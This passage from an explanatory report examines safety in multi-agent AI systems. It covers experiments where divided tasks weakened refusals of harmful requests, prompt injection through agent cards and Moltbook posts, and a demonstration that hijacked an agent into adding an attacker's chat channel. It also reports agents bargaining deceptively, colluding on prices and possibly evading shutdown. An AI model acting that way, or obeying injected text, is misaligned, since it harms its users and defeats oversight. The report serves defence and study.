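Across all 13 configurations, GPT-4o had a higher completion rate in 27 of the 36 multi-agent results than it did as a single agent. No topology was safest in every setting. The star with four specialists was far worse than the chain or the mesh in the browser, but the chain was worst on code.

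In the browser, the system with two specialists was almost four times as likely as the single agent to complete a harmful request. Ordinary performance tests would not have revealed this, because the system completed 95.2% of harmless tasks, slightly more than the single agent's 92.9%.

Some of the differences are too small to interpret. A rough check is to compare the difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, with its standard error:

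$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of tasks. For the single browser agent and the system with two specialists, the difference is 28 percentage points and the standard error about 5.7, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The mesh was only three points below the single agent, with a standard error of about 3.9. That result does not show that a mesh is safer than one agent. The formula treats the two sets of tasks as independent, although the researchers reused the same tasks, so it is only a guide.

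### Why dividing a task can weaken refusals

Hagag and colleagues' main explanation is that each specialist sees only a harmless fragment of the task and no agent judges the whole. In their star design, each specialist started with a fresh prompt containing only the orchestrator's latest instruction. An agent told to fill in one box on a web page has little reason to refuse, even if the complete message is part of a fraud. In the mesh design, agents could see the overall goal, so each had a chance to recognise the harm.

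The code results fit this account. The chain ran from design to coding, review and testing, and refusals during planning fell from 84.4% for the single agent to 8.1% for the chain. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The review agent did not solve this, because it was instructed to check whether the code was correct, and malicious code can be correct.

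In the browser star, refusals during planning fell from 75% for the single agent to 40% with two specialists, even though the orchestrator still saw the full request, so fragmentation cannot be the whole explanation. An orchestrator that sent one action at a time to a single executor refused 82% of requests. Something about managing specialists therefore made the orchestrator less likely to refuse. Hagag and colleagues suggest that it divided up the work without assessing whether the request was safe. None of the agents' prompts contained safety instructions, and the researchers did not test whether asking the orchestrator to assess each request first would restore the refusals.

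Giving agents more information did not reliably make them safer. Hagag and colleagues tested wider memory in the star and the mesh across the three environments. Of the six combinations, only the mesh on code improved consistently, while two got worse and three showed no clear effect. Shared memory may help agents recognise a harmful plan, but it may also help them carry one out. It did make the browser mesh more useful, raising its success on harmless tasks from 81.0% to 97.6%.

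### How far the results reach

The choice of model mattered as much as the architecture. In the browser, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful tasks under any architecture, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. The open model Qwen3-VL completed 9% with a single agent and 40% with two specialists, while Llama 70B rose from 27% to 42%. On code, GPT-5.4 completed no harmful tasks in the single-agent, executor or specialist-star set-ups, and two out of 160 (1.2%) in the chain.

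GPT-5.4's low completion rates leave out some partial harm. When its orchestrator gave one executor a detailed plan in the browser, 25% of attempts included harmful actions without completing the task, compared with 3% for a single agent. A company should count these attempts too, because an agent that fails to complete a fraud may already have sent a message or exposed a document.

The desktop results are much weaker evidence. There were only 44 tasks, so GPT-4o's 4.5% is two cases, and the increase to 9.1% with four specialists is two more. GPT-5.4's rise from 11.4% with a single agent to 15.9% with one executor is also a difference of two tasks. GPT-4o failed almost all the harmless desktop tasks, so the experiment cannot show how it would balance safety and usefulness there.

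The results are somewhat uncertain because language models judged the outcomes. The researchers checked cases that looked wrong, then sampled 10% of the remaining records, where they disagreed with 7% of those judgements and corrected them. Similar errors may remain in the records they did not sample, which could affect a gap of two or three tasks, but hardly the large differences in the browser and code results.

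The experiments tested harmful requests from users, not prompt injections from outsiders, poisoned memory or compromised agents. They therefore do not show which topology would have best resisted the ServiceNow attack. They did not include monitor agents or programs that check each action against a policy, either of which might have caught what the specialists missed. Newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, may behave differently.

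The results are most relevant to a company that lets customers or many employees instruct a group of agents. Such a company cannot rely on testing its agents one at a time. Reid and colleagues recommend assembling the complete system in an isolated environment, starting with few agents and limited actions, and then introducing faults such as missing agents, delayed replies and corrupted messages. This test can show whether a fault spreads through the system. It is expensive because the same starting point can produce different results, so the company has to repeat each run.

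### Cascading errors and runaway delegation

A cascading error begins when one agent makes a mistake and the next accepts it as valid. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical case in which each agent acts reasonably on the information it has. A contractor asks a company chatbot to book a trip to Sydney, and the chatbot passes on the request without a departure airport or a class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city.

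A form with required fields would have prevented this mistake, because the booking agent would have found the departure airport blank and asked for it. Reid and colleagues consider such structured handoffs among the most useful controls. They cite research by Cemri and colleagues that attributes about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification. But a form doesn't ensure that its entries are true, so important details still need checking against a trusted record.

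Early mistakes are especially harmful. In a study by Barrak, one agent planned a task, another carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. Checking the plan carefully may therefore prevent more failures than adding another reviewer at the end.

Delegation can also get out of control. If an agent starts three helpers and every new helper starts three more, the fifth round alone creates 243 agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical system in which a small fault makes agents repeatedly revise their plans and hand vague tasks to one another. The extra messages and tool calls strain the system until parts of it fail. Agents then fill the gaps with invented results, which other agents accept.

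In the same scenario, one agent picks a malicious outside tool while the system is in this state. The tool returns harmful instructions, which compromise another agent because it trusts messages from its peers, and an ordinary fault becomes a security breach. Limits on the number of agents and tool calls and on total cost would stop the growth early if software outside the agents enforces them. Helpers may also keep running after the agent that started them stops, so a shutdown has to include them.

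### Identical faults across copies

Agents check one another best when they make different mistakes. Copies of one agent share its model, instructions and blind spots. A phrase in an invoice that misleads one copy will probably mislead many others, so a company that runs hundreds of copies may make the same wrong payment hundreds of times.

The effect on a second review is easy to calculate. Let $q$ be the chance that one reviewer misses an error, and let $\rho$ measure how strongly the two reviewers' misses coincide, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always miss the same errors. The chance that both miss it is

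$$P(\text{both miss}) = q^2 + \rho\, q(1-q)$$

If two reviewers each miss 10% of errors and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. If their misses have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, they miss 5.5%, and with $\rho = 1$ the second reviewer catches no errors that the first missed.

Using different models reduces the overlap in agents' errors but does not remove it. Kim and colleagues, whom Reid and colleagues cite, compared more than 350 models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Models also tend to change their answers to agree with a group, so a discussion can turn one agent's error into a unanimous one. Asking each agent for an answer before it sees the others' avoids this pressure, but does not help if they all start with the same mistake.

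### Separate duties and independent review

Companies have long divided sensitive work so that no employee can both request and approve a payment. Agents can divide work the same way. In the earlier invoice example, the intake agent could pass on a false account number but could not pay anyone. If the payment agent accepts only a few fixed fields, a hijacked intake agent cannot give it free-form instructions either.

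This separation is an advantage over a single agent that does both jobs, but only if permissions still hold when the agents communicate. They did not hold in the ServiceNow case, where the two agents had different tools but one could recruit the other and both used the administrator's access. A company can reduce this risk by narrowing the authority passed on at each handoff.

An independent reviewer also needs the power to stop the work. It should see the original request, because one part of a harmful task may look harmless on its own, and it should be told to check whether the action is permitted as well as whether the work is correct. Ideally it runs on a different model from the agent it reviews. For facts that ordinary software can verify, a simple program is more predictable than another agent, and persuasive text cannot change its answer.

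Reid and colleagues also advise companies to consider whether a task needs autonomous agents. If the steps are always the same, a fixed program can call a language model where it needs one, and no agent has to choose the next step. Dividing the work among agents makes more sense when the task requires such choices and the company can give each agent different access.

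## Agents that deal with other organisations' agents

When a company's purchasing agent buys from another company's sales agent, neither company can inspect the other's agent, correct its instructions or switch it off. Each company can limit its own agent, but otherwise relies on contracts, shared software and caution. The companies also want different things, so harm can follow even when both agents do what they were asked. Such dealings are still uncommon. Pactum's agents negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, for example, but Reid and colleagues report that the suppliers still use human negotiators.

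### The three governance tiers

In their August 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort groups of agents into three tiers according to the minimum governance that binds any two agents that interact.

| Tier | What trust rests on | Failures it adds | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance: one organisation governs every agent | Provenance, since the organisation knows each agent directly | Misunderstandings between agents, errors that spread | The organisation |
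| Federated governance: several organisations accept shared rules | Mediation, through the rules and the shared platform | Deceptive bargaining, collusion, overuse of shared resources, deals nobody authorised | Each organisation for its own agents; the platform or the members jointly for what passes between them |
| Open environment: no common authority | Verification, or nothing | One party posing as many, infection through public tools, capture of shared infrastructure | Each organisation for its own agents; standards bodies and operators of public infrastructure for the rest |

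The risks accumulate, so agents in an open environment can also make every mistake that agents inside one company make. A single company can fix a smaller share of the risks there. In the federated tier, a contract can require members to test their agents together and report incidents, and shared software can enforce message formats or pause trading. Nobody can require these measures in an open environment.

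A company can change tier without noticing. If it builds a customer service agent for human customers and one of them uses an AI browser to contact it, the company's agent is dealing with an agent that the company does not control. The arrangement is federated if the customer has logged in and reliably follows the terms of use, and open if the visitor is anonymous. The company cannot count on visitors to disclose that they are using an agent, so it has to test for both arrangements.

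The tiers show who can repair a problem, but not how dangerous a deployment is. An agent that answers strangers' questions from a product catalogue may do less harm in an open environment than a payment agent does in a vetted marketplace. Reid and colleagues therefore offer companies two ways to operate in open environments: give the agent few tools and a narrow job, or let a general-purpose agent rely on voluntary standards for identity and reputation. Most of the infrastructure for these standards is immature.

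Some of the failures in the last row are still conjecture. The report discusses agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, and groups of agents that gain lasting control of the registries others depend on, but it acknowledges that nobody has observed agents capturing infrastructure at scale. There is firmer evidence that AI is changing what agents find in those registries. The report cites research from the UK's AI Security Institute that found signs of AI authorship in 6% of MCP servers in early 2025 and 62% a year later. This increase doesn't show that anyone has lost control of the tools.

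### What the Agent2Agent protocol supplies

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a common standard for delegating work from one agent to another, whereas MCP connects an agent to tools and data. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, explains that the protocol standardises four things:

- An agent card is a published file that describes an agent, its skills, its address and how to log in.
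- A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a current state, such as "working" or "completed".
- A message carries text, files or structured data between the agents.
- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a quotation.

A2A treats the other agent as opaque. A buyer's agent sees the seller's agent card and the progress of the task, but not the seller's model, tools, memory or plans. This lets companies work together without revealing how their agents operate. It also means the buyer cannot tell whether a prompt injection has hijacked the seller's agent.

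The protocol has no standard registry for finding agents, no shared definitions of skills and no payment system, so the parties have to work these out themselves. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that more than 150 organisations back A2A and that it runs in production in supply chains and financial services. The foundation has hosted the project since August 2026, and its figure does not measure transactions between companies.

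### Finding the seller and checking its identity

A company's agent that buys server hardware needs a seller's agent card before it can send an order. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes three ways to get one. The buyer's staff can enter a known supplier's details by hand, the agent can fetch the card from a standard address on the supplier's website, or it can search a registry. Manual entry is the hardest for an outsider to influence, but it finds no new suppliers. The standard address works only if the agent already has the right domain name, and the reliability of a registry depends on how well it vets its entries.

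Agents can also search for a tool or another agent during a task, when they need one. *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, covers this case. Searching mid-task is more flexible, but text the agent has just read can influence what it searches for.

An impostor can copy a real supplier's card and change only the address to which the buyer's agent sends its orders. Security researchers call this shadowing. A malicious card can also hide a prompt injection in its descriptions or examples, and this text may enter the prompt of the buyer's agent before the two agents exchange any messages. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework that supports A2A, adds that a substituted card could remove a login requirement or list abilities that the real agent lacks.

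Under the protocol, the seller's software puts the card into a fixed format and signs it with a private key. The buyer's software checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if the card has changed since it was signed. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), this lets the buyer confirm that the card came from the claimed domain.

A fraudster can register a domain name that resembles a supplier's, publish a card there and sign it correctly, so a valid signature doesn't show that the domain belongs to an honest supplier. Ghumare therefore advises developers to verify the signature, then decide separately whether to trust the organisation that holds the key. In AG2's framework, signing and checking are both optional, so a supplier's signature protects only the buyers who check it.

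The seller also has to identify the buyer. It needs a credential showing that the agent acts for the company and is allowed to make this kind of purchase, because an agent that gives a genuine company name may still lack permission to spend the company's money.

Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists impersonation and shadowing among the risks of adopting A2A. This is a threat assessment rather than a record of attacks, but the threat is credible because criminals already use look-alike domains against people.

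### Messages, commitments and payment

Agents can misunderstand each other even if every message is correctly formatted. The buyer's agent may treat "deadline" as the day the servers must arrive, while the seller's agent treats it as the day they leave the warehouse. A2A gives both agents a structure for sending the date but does not define what the date means. Reid and colleagues recommend that members of a shared platform agree on a vocabulary, and that both agents send a structured statement of the terms before they commit.

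A seller's agent may also suggest continuing the negotiation on a chat service. If the buyer's agent agrees, it loses the protection of the original platform's logs and rules. The security firm Zenity Labs demonstrated a related weakness by using a prompt injection to make an OpenClaw agent add a new chat connection, through which it accepted messages from an attacker's bot. The buyer's company can prevent this by allowing its agent to connect only to listed services.

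When negotiating, agents told to keep information private often disclose it by being helpful, for example by explaining why they cannot accept an offer. Filtering each message does not fully solve this, because the other side can also learn from the pattern of refusals and concessions. A company buying something could withhold its maximum price from the agent and have a separate program accept or reject each offer, but a seller who made enough offers could still work out the limit.

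Once an agent commits its organisation to a deal, an internal mistake affects the other company too. In a hypothetical case from Reid and colleagues, a manager means to authorise an agent to spend $10,000 on servers but enters $20,000. The manager corrects the limit during negotiations, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The seller has acted properly and may already have set the stock aside. The buyer cannot simply reverse the order and has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

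The agent should have checked its authority again just before committing. A cooling-off period would give the manager another chance to intervene, but the seller would have to hold stock for a buyer who may withdraw. The period therefore suits large or unusual orders better than routine ones.

In A2A version 1.0, an agent that needs a credential or a person's approval can pause a task by marking it as waiting for authorisation. The request can then pass up a chain of agents to someone who can answer it. The pause itself grants no permission, and an approval obtained during one pause does not automatically cover later messages. Ghumare advises sending the credential outside the chain, because otherwise every agent along the way could read it.

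Payment happens outside A2A. Google Cloud and PayPal are working on a separate layer for authorising payments. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets some bank customers authorise an agent to buy things, and the merchant and banks can recognise that an agent made the purchase. This makes it harder to pass off an agent's payment as the cardholder's own, but it does not show whether the agent bought what the customer wanted or whether the goods arrived.

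Settling those disputes depends on records, and each company normally holds only its own. Signing helps because a company cannot later deny having made a signed record, but the record can still be false. If the buyer's log shows a price of $9,000 and the seller's shows $12,000, both signatures can be valid. A shared log that neither side can alter unnoticed would show what each agent sent, but not how either agent interpreted it.

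### Conflicting incentives and collusion

An agent may bargain dishonestly even if nobody tells it to. For example, it could invent a rival offer to get a lower price. Reid and colleagues cite trading simulations in which agents bargained in bad faith, and describe a strategy of building trust over several deals and then breaking an agreement when the stakes are highest. They also cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better outcomes in negotiations. A small supplier with a cheaper, less capable model could therefore lose money even if neither agent lies.

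Agents are also poor at spotting deception. In WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. Werewolf differs from a negotiation over servers, but the result suggests that it is risky to let an agent judge whether a counterparty is honest. Payment limits and approval for large orders do not depend on that judgement.

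With collusion, the agents' interests align at the customers' expense. Pricing agents can discuss a strategy openly, send hidden signals or settle on high prices just by watching each other. This last form, tacit collusion, needs no communication at all. Suppose two sellers charge the same high price and each earns $a$ a day. A seller who cuts the price earns $b$ a day until the rival matches it, after $t$ days. Both then earn $c$ a day for the $T$ days that the low price lasts. Cutting the price pays only if

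$$(b-a)\,t > (a-c)\,T$$

Let $a$ be $100, $b$ be $180 and $c$ be $60, and suppose the low price lasts 30 days after the rival responds. If the rival takes 30 days to respond, the seller gains $2,400 and then loses $1,200, so the cut is worthwhile. If the rival's agent responds within an hour, the gain is about $3 and the loss is still $1,200. Fast repricing can therefore keep prices high even if each agent pursues only its own profit.

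There is evidence of this from a real market, though not with language models. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms. Language-model agents have also reached prices above the competitive level, but the evidence comes from simulations. The evidence for collusion through hidden signals is weaker still. Buscemi and colleagues found that GPT-4o agents could develop the kind of signalling that covert collusion would need, but did not show the agents colluding.

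A company that profits from collusion has little reason to look for it, so the marketplace has to monitor for it. It can look for sellers whose prices rise together, but a higher wholesale price would produce the same pattern, so it also needs data on costs. The agents' written reasoning may reveal a strategy for colluding, but training agents to avoid suspicious statements could teach them to coordinate in less visible ways.

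Reid and colleagues suggest mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, mainly to stop many agents from reacting to one another at once. They cite the 2010 Flash Crash, when algorithmic trading contributed to a brief fall of about $1 trillion in the value of US shares. A delay would also help by increasing $t$ in the formula above, so a seller who cut prices would keep the extra customers for longer.

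Agents can also harm one another by competing for a shared resource. In the GovSim simulations, language models given neutral instructions usually exhausted shared resources such as a fishery quickly, even though a sustainable strategy was available. A company that tells its own agent to take less may only leave more for the others, so quotas work better if the shared platform enforces them on everyone.

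### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that attracted wide attention in early 2026, is the best-known open environment for agents. According to Tenable, a security firm, it resembles the discussion site Reddit and mainly serves OpenClaw agents, which check in every four hours to read posts. Many of these agents can open their users' files and accounts, so a stranger's post can reach an agent that has this access.

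Moltbook's most publicised failure was an ordinary database fault. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* reports that the security firm Wiz found a key in the website's public code that gave anyone full access to the database. According to Fortune (2026), outsiders could read thousands of private messages, over 35,000 email addresses and the access keys of 1.5 million agents. The same mistake would have exposed a website for people, and standard access rules would have prevented it. SiliconANGLE (2026) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the data before Moltbook fixed the fault.

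The fault did have consequences specific to agents. Wiz's Gal Nagli obtained credentials that would have let him pose as any agent on the site, and outsiders could edit existing posts. Someone could have added malicious instructions to a post after an agent's owner had judged it harmless but before the agent's next visit.

Other problems would have remained even if the database had been secure. In a risk assessment that Reid and colleagues cite, Riegler and Gautam counted 506 attempted prompt injections on Moltbook in 72 hours, including 60 duplicate posts from one source. These were real attempts to control other people's agents through the posts that agents normally read on the site. The count does not show how many agents obeyed.

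Moltbook also could not establish who was posting. Wiz traced the 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each, and Fortune (2026) reports that the site had no checks to distinguish real AI from scripts. Reid and colleagues treat this as some evidence of identity fabrication, the basis of a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. Owning 88 agents becomes an attack when the owner uses them to imitate independent opinions. For example, if ten honest customers give a seller an average of two stars out of five, 90 fake five-star ratings raise the average to 4.7.

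Moltbook is also poor evidence of how agents behave on their own, because a person may have written any of its striking conversations. It is better evidence of what attackers try when many agents read the same public text.

### Vetted networks or open ones

Companies that want their agents to trade can join a network whose operator vets the members, or deal with anyone who can prove an identity. Wibowo and Polyzos say an open network would need standard protocols, a way to register and find agents, vetting of shared resources, and oversight. Their open network would still include vetting, so the main disagreement is over whether one operator should decide who may take part.

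The advantage of a vetted network is that its operator can respond when a deal goes wrong, by suspending an agent, comparing both sides' records or expelling a member that cheats. In return, members give up contact with sellers outside the network and let the operator decide who may trade. Small suppliers may find admission too costly, and an attacker who compromises the operator could affect every member. Networks built on different vendors' systems may also be unable to connect to each other.

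An open network lets a buyer find any seller and has no gatekeeper. Verifiable identities are meant to replace the gatekeeper by preventing a cheat from returning under a new name. This works only if each identity can be traced to a person or company, which reduces privacy. It also requires issuers that everyone trusts, and Reid and colleagues find that no widely trusted issuer exists for agents. Revoking a credential is difficult too, because no central authority can notify everyone who might rely on it.

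They compare the missing issuer to Let's Encrypt, the free service that helped make encrypted connections to websites nearly universal. The comparison supports the claim that shared identity infrastructure can spread quickly. But a website's certificate shows who controls a domain, and dishonest sites can get one too. Verifying an agent's identity would not show that its owner is honest either, and it would deter fraud only if a court, marketplace or reputation system could penalise the owner.

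Vetted networks are currently the better choice for purchases that are hard to reverse, because they can offer a dispute process that open networks lack. Open networks are less risky when an agent only collects quotations and has no private data or power to pay. A company could let such an agent search open networks for server hardware, then place the order through a marketplace that has vetted the seller.

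## Identity and access control in each architecture

An agent needs a credential to place an order, read a mailbox or change a file. It can use its user's login, a shared service account, or its own identity with rights that a person or company has delegated to it. This choice affects how much a thief could do with the credential and whether anyone could later distinguish the agent's actions from its user's. Agents still commonly use their users' logins or shared accounts because these are quick to set up, although security agencies recommend that every agent have its own identity.

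### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent that uses a person's login looks like that person to every system it contacts. In the invoice example, the clerk has already signed in, so nobody has to configure anything, and the agent can open whatever the clerk can. The logs then show the clerk as the author of every action. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something even if they deny it. If money goes to the wrong account, the clerk can blame the agent, and the company may have no record of which of them made the payment.

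A service account belongs to software instead of a person, which suits work that continues overnight, but its permissions often cover everyone it serves. An agent may log in to the account with an API key, a fixed string of characters that works for anyone who has a copy. According to NIST, companies often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs, where a thief or another agent can find them.

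An agent with its own identity can use a credential that names both the agent and the person it works for. The IETF draft *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) requires services to consider both names when deciding whether to allow a request. A service could then let a clerk change a supplier's bank details but refuse the same change from an agent acting for the clerk. The clerk approves the agent's access without giving the agent a password.

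| Architecture | Usual source of authority | What a stolen credential could open |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded agent | The user's login to the host application, or a vendor's token for connected products | The user's records in the host, or the customer's records in the connected product |
| Agent on a laptop or in a browser | The user's own logins | Every service that accepts the stolen login |
| Agent on a server | A service account | The records of everyone the account serves |
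| Several agents in one organisation | One user's login or a shared role, sometimes separate accounts | Whatever any agent with the same credential may do |
| Agents of different organisations | A credential that each organisation issues to its own agent | Whatever the other side lets that agent do, such as placing orders in its owner's name |

The middle column is based on the products and incidents described so far rather than a survey. NIST's account of common practices is based on public comments and discussions with companies, so it does not show how many agents use each method either.

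An agent with its own identity can still have broad permissions. If it has administrator rights, it could do more damage than an agent that uses a junior clerk's login. The risk also depends on the type of token. Anyone who obtains a bearer token can use it. Other tokens work only with a private key that the agent holds, so a thief who copies one from a log would also need to steal the key.

### From a task to a short-lived credential

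OpenAI's enterprise guide describes a way to give an agent authority for one task at a time. Suppose the clerk asks an agent on the company's server to match a supplier's invoices to purchase orders and draft the payments:

1. The clerk signs in through the company's usual login system. The agent's runtime, the software environment in which it works, proves its own identity separately.
2. The company's systems create a task token. It ties the work to this clerk and this runtime, and it sets out the permitted purpose and scope.
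3. When the agent needs the invoices, the harness exchanges the task token for a narrower credential. This lasts a short time and covers one resource and one kind of action, such as reading invoices in the accounting system.
4. The accounting system checks who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what limits before it returns the invoices.
5. If the agent needs something outside the scope, such as permission to release a payment, it pauses until someone grants it. The temporary authority expires when the task ends.

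The exchange in step 3 lets the company refuse access before a usable credential exists. The accounting system still needs its own check because an agent might reach the system by another route.

Kasselman and colleagues prohibit giving the model access to any of these credentials, so that a prompt injection cannot extract them. The agent's access token can also leak inside the accounting system, where a request may pass through several smaller programs. If each program receives the token, any one of them can expose it by writing it to a log. Kasselman and colleagues therefore recommend exchanging the access token for a transaction token that is valid for a single transaction with fixed details. Someone who found that transaction token in a log could not use it to raise the amount or start another payment.

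The hardest part is deciding the scope in step 2. The clerk's request is in ordinary English, but the accounting system needs a list of permissions. Kasselman and colleagues expect this translation to happen in a planning step before the agent requests access, but their draft does not specify a method. If the company fixes the scope before the agent opens an invoice, text hidden in the invoice cannot influence that scope. But some tasks only become clear once the agent has read something, and any permission it requests after that may reflect an attacker's instructions.

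A company can set up the whole sequence for an agent on its own server, but for an embedded agent, the vendor has to support it. On a laptop, a narrow task credential gives little protection if the agent can also read the developer's permanent keys from a file, so the company has to move those keys out of the agent's reach first.

### An illustration with sets

A simple rule for an agent's authority is that it may do only what its user may do, what its own grant allows and what the task needs. If $U$, $G$ and $T$ are those three sets of actions, the agent's effective authority is their intersection:

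$$E = U \cap G \cap T$$

The permissions below are made up to illustrate the rule. The agent also works for the finance director, so it has permission to release payments.

| Action | Clerk may do it ($U$) | Agent's grant allows it ($G$) | Task needs it ($T$) | Allowed ($E$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read purchase orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Draft payments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
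| Email suppliers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Change bank details | Yes | No | No | No |
| Release payments | No | Yes | No | No |

A confused deputy goes beyond $E$ because some system checks only one of the sets. If the payment system checks only the agent's grant, the clerk can ask the agent to release a payment the clerk has no right to release. If the agent uses the clerk's login, the accounting system checks only the clerk's rights. An instruction hidden in an invoice could then make the agent change a supplier's bank details, even though neither its grant nor the task includes that change.

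Enforcing the intersection would block both actions, but a fraudulent invoice could still lead the agent to draft a false payment, because drafting payments is part of the task.

When an agent hands work to another, the second agent should start from what the first was allowed to do:

$$E_{n+1} = E_n \cap G_{n+1} \cap T_{n+1}$$

Suppose the clerk's agent passes the matching to a second agent, which has a grant to read invoices and to read and edit purchase orders. Matching only requires reading, so the second agent can read invoices and orders but cannot edit orders or draft payments. It then asks a third agent to extract the figures from scanned invoices. The third agent can also read contracts for its other work, but in this task it can read only invoices:

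$$
\begin{aligned}
E_0 &= \{\text{read invoices, read orders, draft payments}\}\\
E_1 &= \{\text{read invoices, read orders}\}\\
E_2 &= \{\text{read invoices}\}
\end{aligned}
$$

Under this rule, authority can only shrink as a task passes from one agent to the next, whatever permissions the later agents hold. In the ServiceNow case, authority grew because an agent that could only categorise tickets recruited one that could read and change records. The rule would have stopped the second agent from copying a confidential ticket, because categorising a ticket did not require that.

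Real permissions also need limits on records, amounts and time, such as access to one supplier's invoices for one hour. The sets also treat each action separately, but two permissions can be more dangerous together, such as reading sensitive data and sending messages outside the company. OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations of permissions as well as individual ones.

### Passing authority between agents

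If specialised agents share a credential, a company loses the separate permissions that IMDA associates with them. At an IETF meeting in July 2026, Karthik Rampalli described systems in which an orchestrator starts other agents that use its credential. Every request then appears to come from the orchestrator, so the service receiving the requests cannot give an agent that reads web pages fewer rights than one that makes payments, and an investigator cannot tell which agent acted.

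Others at the meeting questioned whether this needs a new standard. One asked how agents could share a credential that requires proof of a private key. Another pointed to existing measures in OAuth, the widely used system for delegating access, that could prevent the sharing. These objections suggest that companies could avoid much of the problem with existing technology but would still need a way to narrow each agent's rights at every handoff, which a key does not do by itself.

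Handoffs between organisations are harder because each organisation runs its own authorisation server, the system that issues access tokens. Kasselman and colleagues recommend a two-step exchange. A buyer's agent first exchanges its token for a grant that the seller's authorisation server recognises, then presents the grant to that server to get a token for the seller's system. This keeps the buyer's original token away from the seller. The exchange works only if the seller's server already trusts the buyer's, so it does not help when agents from unconnected organisations meet on an open network.

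### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance give specific, though voluntary, advice on identity and privilege:

- Each agent should have a distinct cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates.
- Agents should authenticate every call to other agents and to services through mutual TLS, an encrypted connection in which both sides present certificates.
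- The organisation should keep a trusted registry that links each identity to approved roles. It should refuse any agent or key that is missing from the registry, and regularly compare the registry with the agents actually running.
- Delegations should expire, and the organisation should record the chain of grants behind them.
- Agents should not be able to change their own privileges.

Distinct keys make a theft easier to contain. If ten agents share a key and someone steals it, the company has to cut off all ten, and it cannot tell from its logs which requests were the thief's. A thief with a trusted agent's identity may also escape detection for a while, like the attacker in the agencies' procurement example. The ban on changing privileges protects all the other limits, because an agent that can edit its own grant can add any action to $G$ in the set example.

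Mutual TLS can fail to identify an agent behind a proxy or gateway. Kasselman and colleagues point out that these often end one encrypted connection and start another, so the receiving service gets the proxy's certificate instead of the agent's. IMDA recommends a proxy to control what an agent sends out. A company that uses one may also need the agent to sign each request, so that the receiving service can still verify which agent sent it. Neither mutual TLS nor request signing detects whether a prompt injection has hijacked the agent that holds the key.

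A central registry of agents cannot block an agent that uses an employee's login, because the service cannot distinguish the agent from the employee, who is entitled to access. NIST adds that agents on users' machines make such a registry hard to maintain. The problem is worse for businesses that serve the public, because they have little control over their customers' agents and may be unable to tell them from people. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, is working on credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes this work as at an early stage.

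### Why a check at start-up is not enough

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation connects a scheduling component from another company and grants broad access when the system starts. An attacker later compromises the component. The agent still relies on stored permission decisions, so the attacker can use sensitive account-management functions. Because the organisation has not separated its agents properly, the attacker also reaches those that handle billing and refunds.

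An access check done only at start-up misses later changes. The user may change jobs, an attacker may compromise a component, or the agent may read something that alters its plan. If a clerk moves to another department at noon, an agent that started at nine can still open the invoices that clerk used to handle. The flaw lasts much longer on a server, where an agent can run for months, than on a laptop, where it might run for only a few minutes.

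The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation for each request at a central policy service. Kasselman and colleagues also suggest that systems subscribe to notices of security events, such as a session ending or an account appearing compromised. On receiving a notice, a system must stop using any stored access decision that is no longer valid.

Checking every request with a central service adds some delay, and if the service fails, the company has to choose between stopping its agents and letting them work unchecked. Short-lived credentials are a compromise, since a token that lasts ten minutes limits the exposure to ten minutes even if no revocation notice arrives. But frequent checks help only if the policy is narrow. If it always lets the ticket agent manage accounts, the check will approve an attacker's request too.

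### The state of the standards

Kasselman and colleagues mostly combine existing standards in their draft. They treat an agent as a workload, meaning a running piece of software, and give it a single identifier and short-lived credentials, as companies already do for other software. They submitted the first version as individuals on 2 March 2026, and the third revision followed on 6 July. By 9 September, the IETF's working group on workload identity had adopted the draft and replaced it with its own version, according to the draft's record. OpenAI's August guide still lists it as an individual draft. Adoption commits the group to working on the draft, which is not yet a standard.

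The draft had broad support, but some participants criticized it. According to IETF minutes (2026), one participant said in June that it felt like a "shopping list of standards" because it did not clearly explain how the parts work together. Another wanted it to cover chains of several agents. In July, one person opposed adopting the draft at that stage, arguing that it conflated definitions, and another doubted that every agent is a workload.

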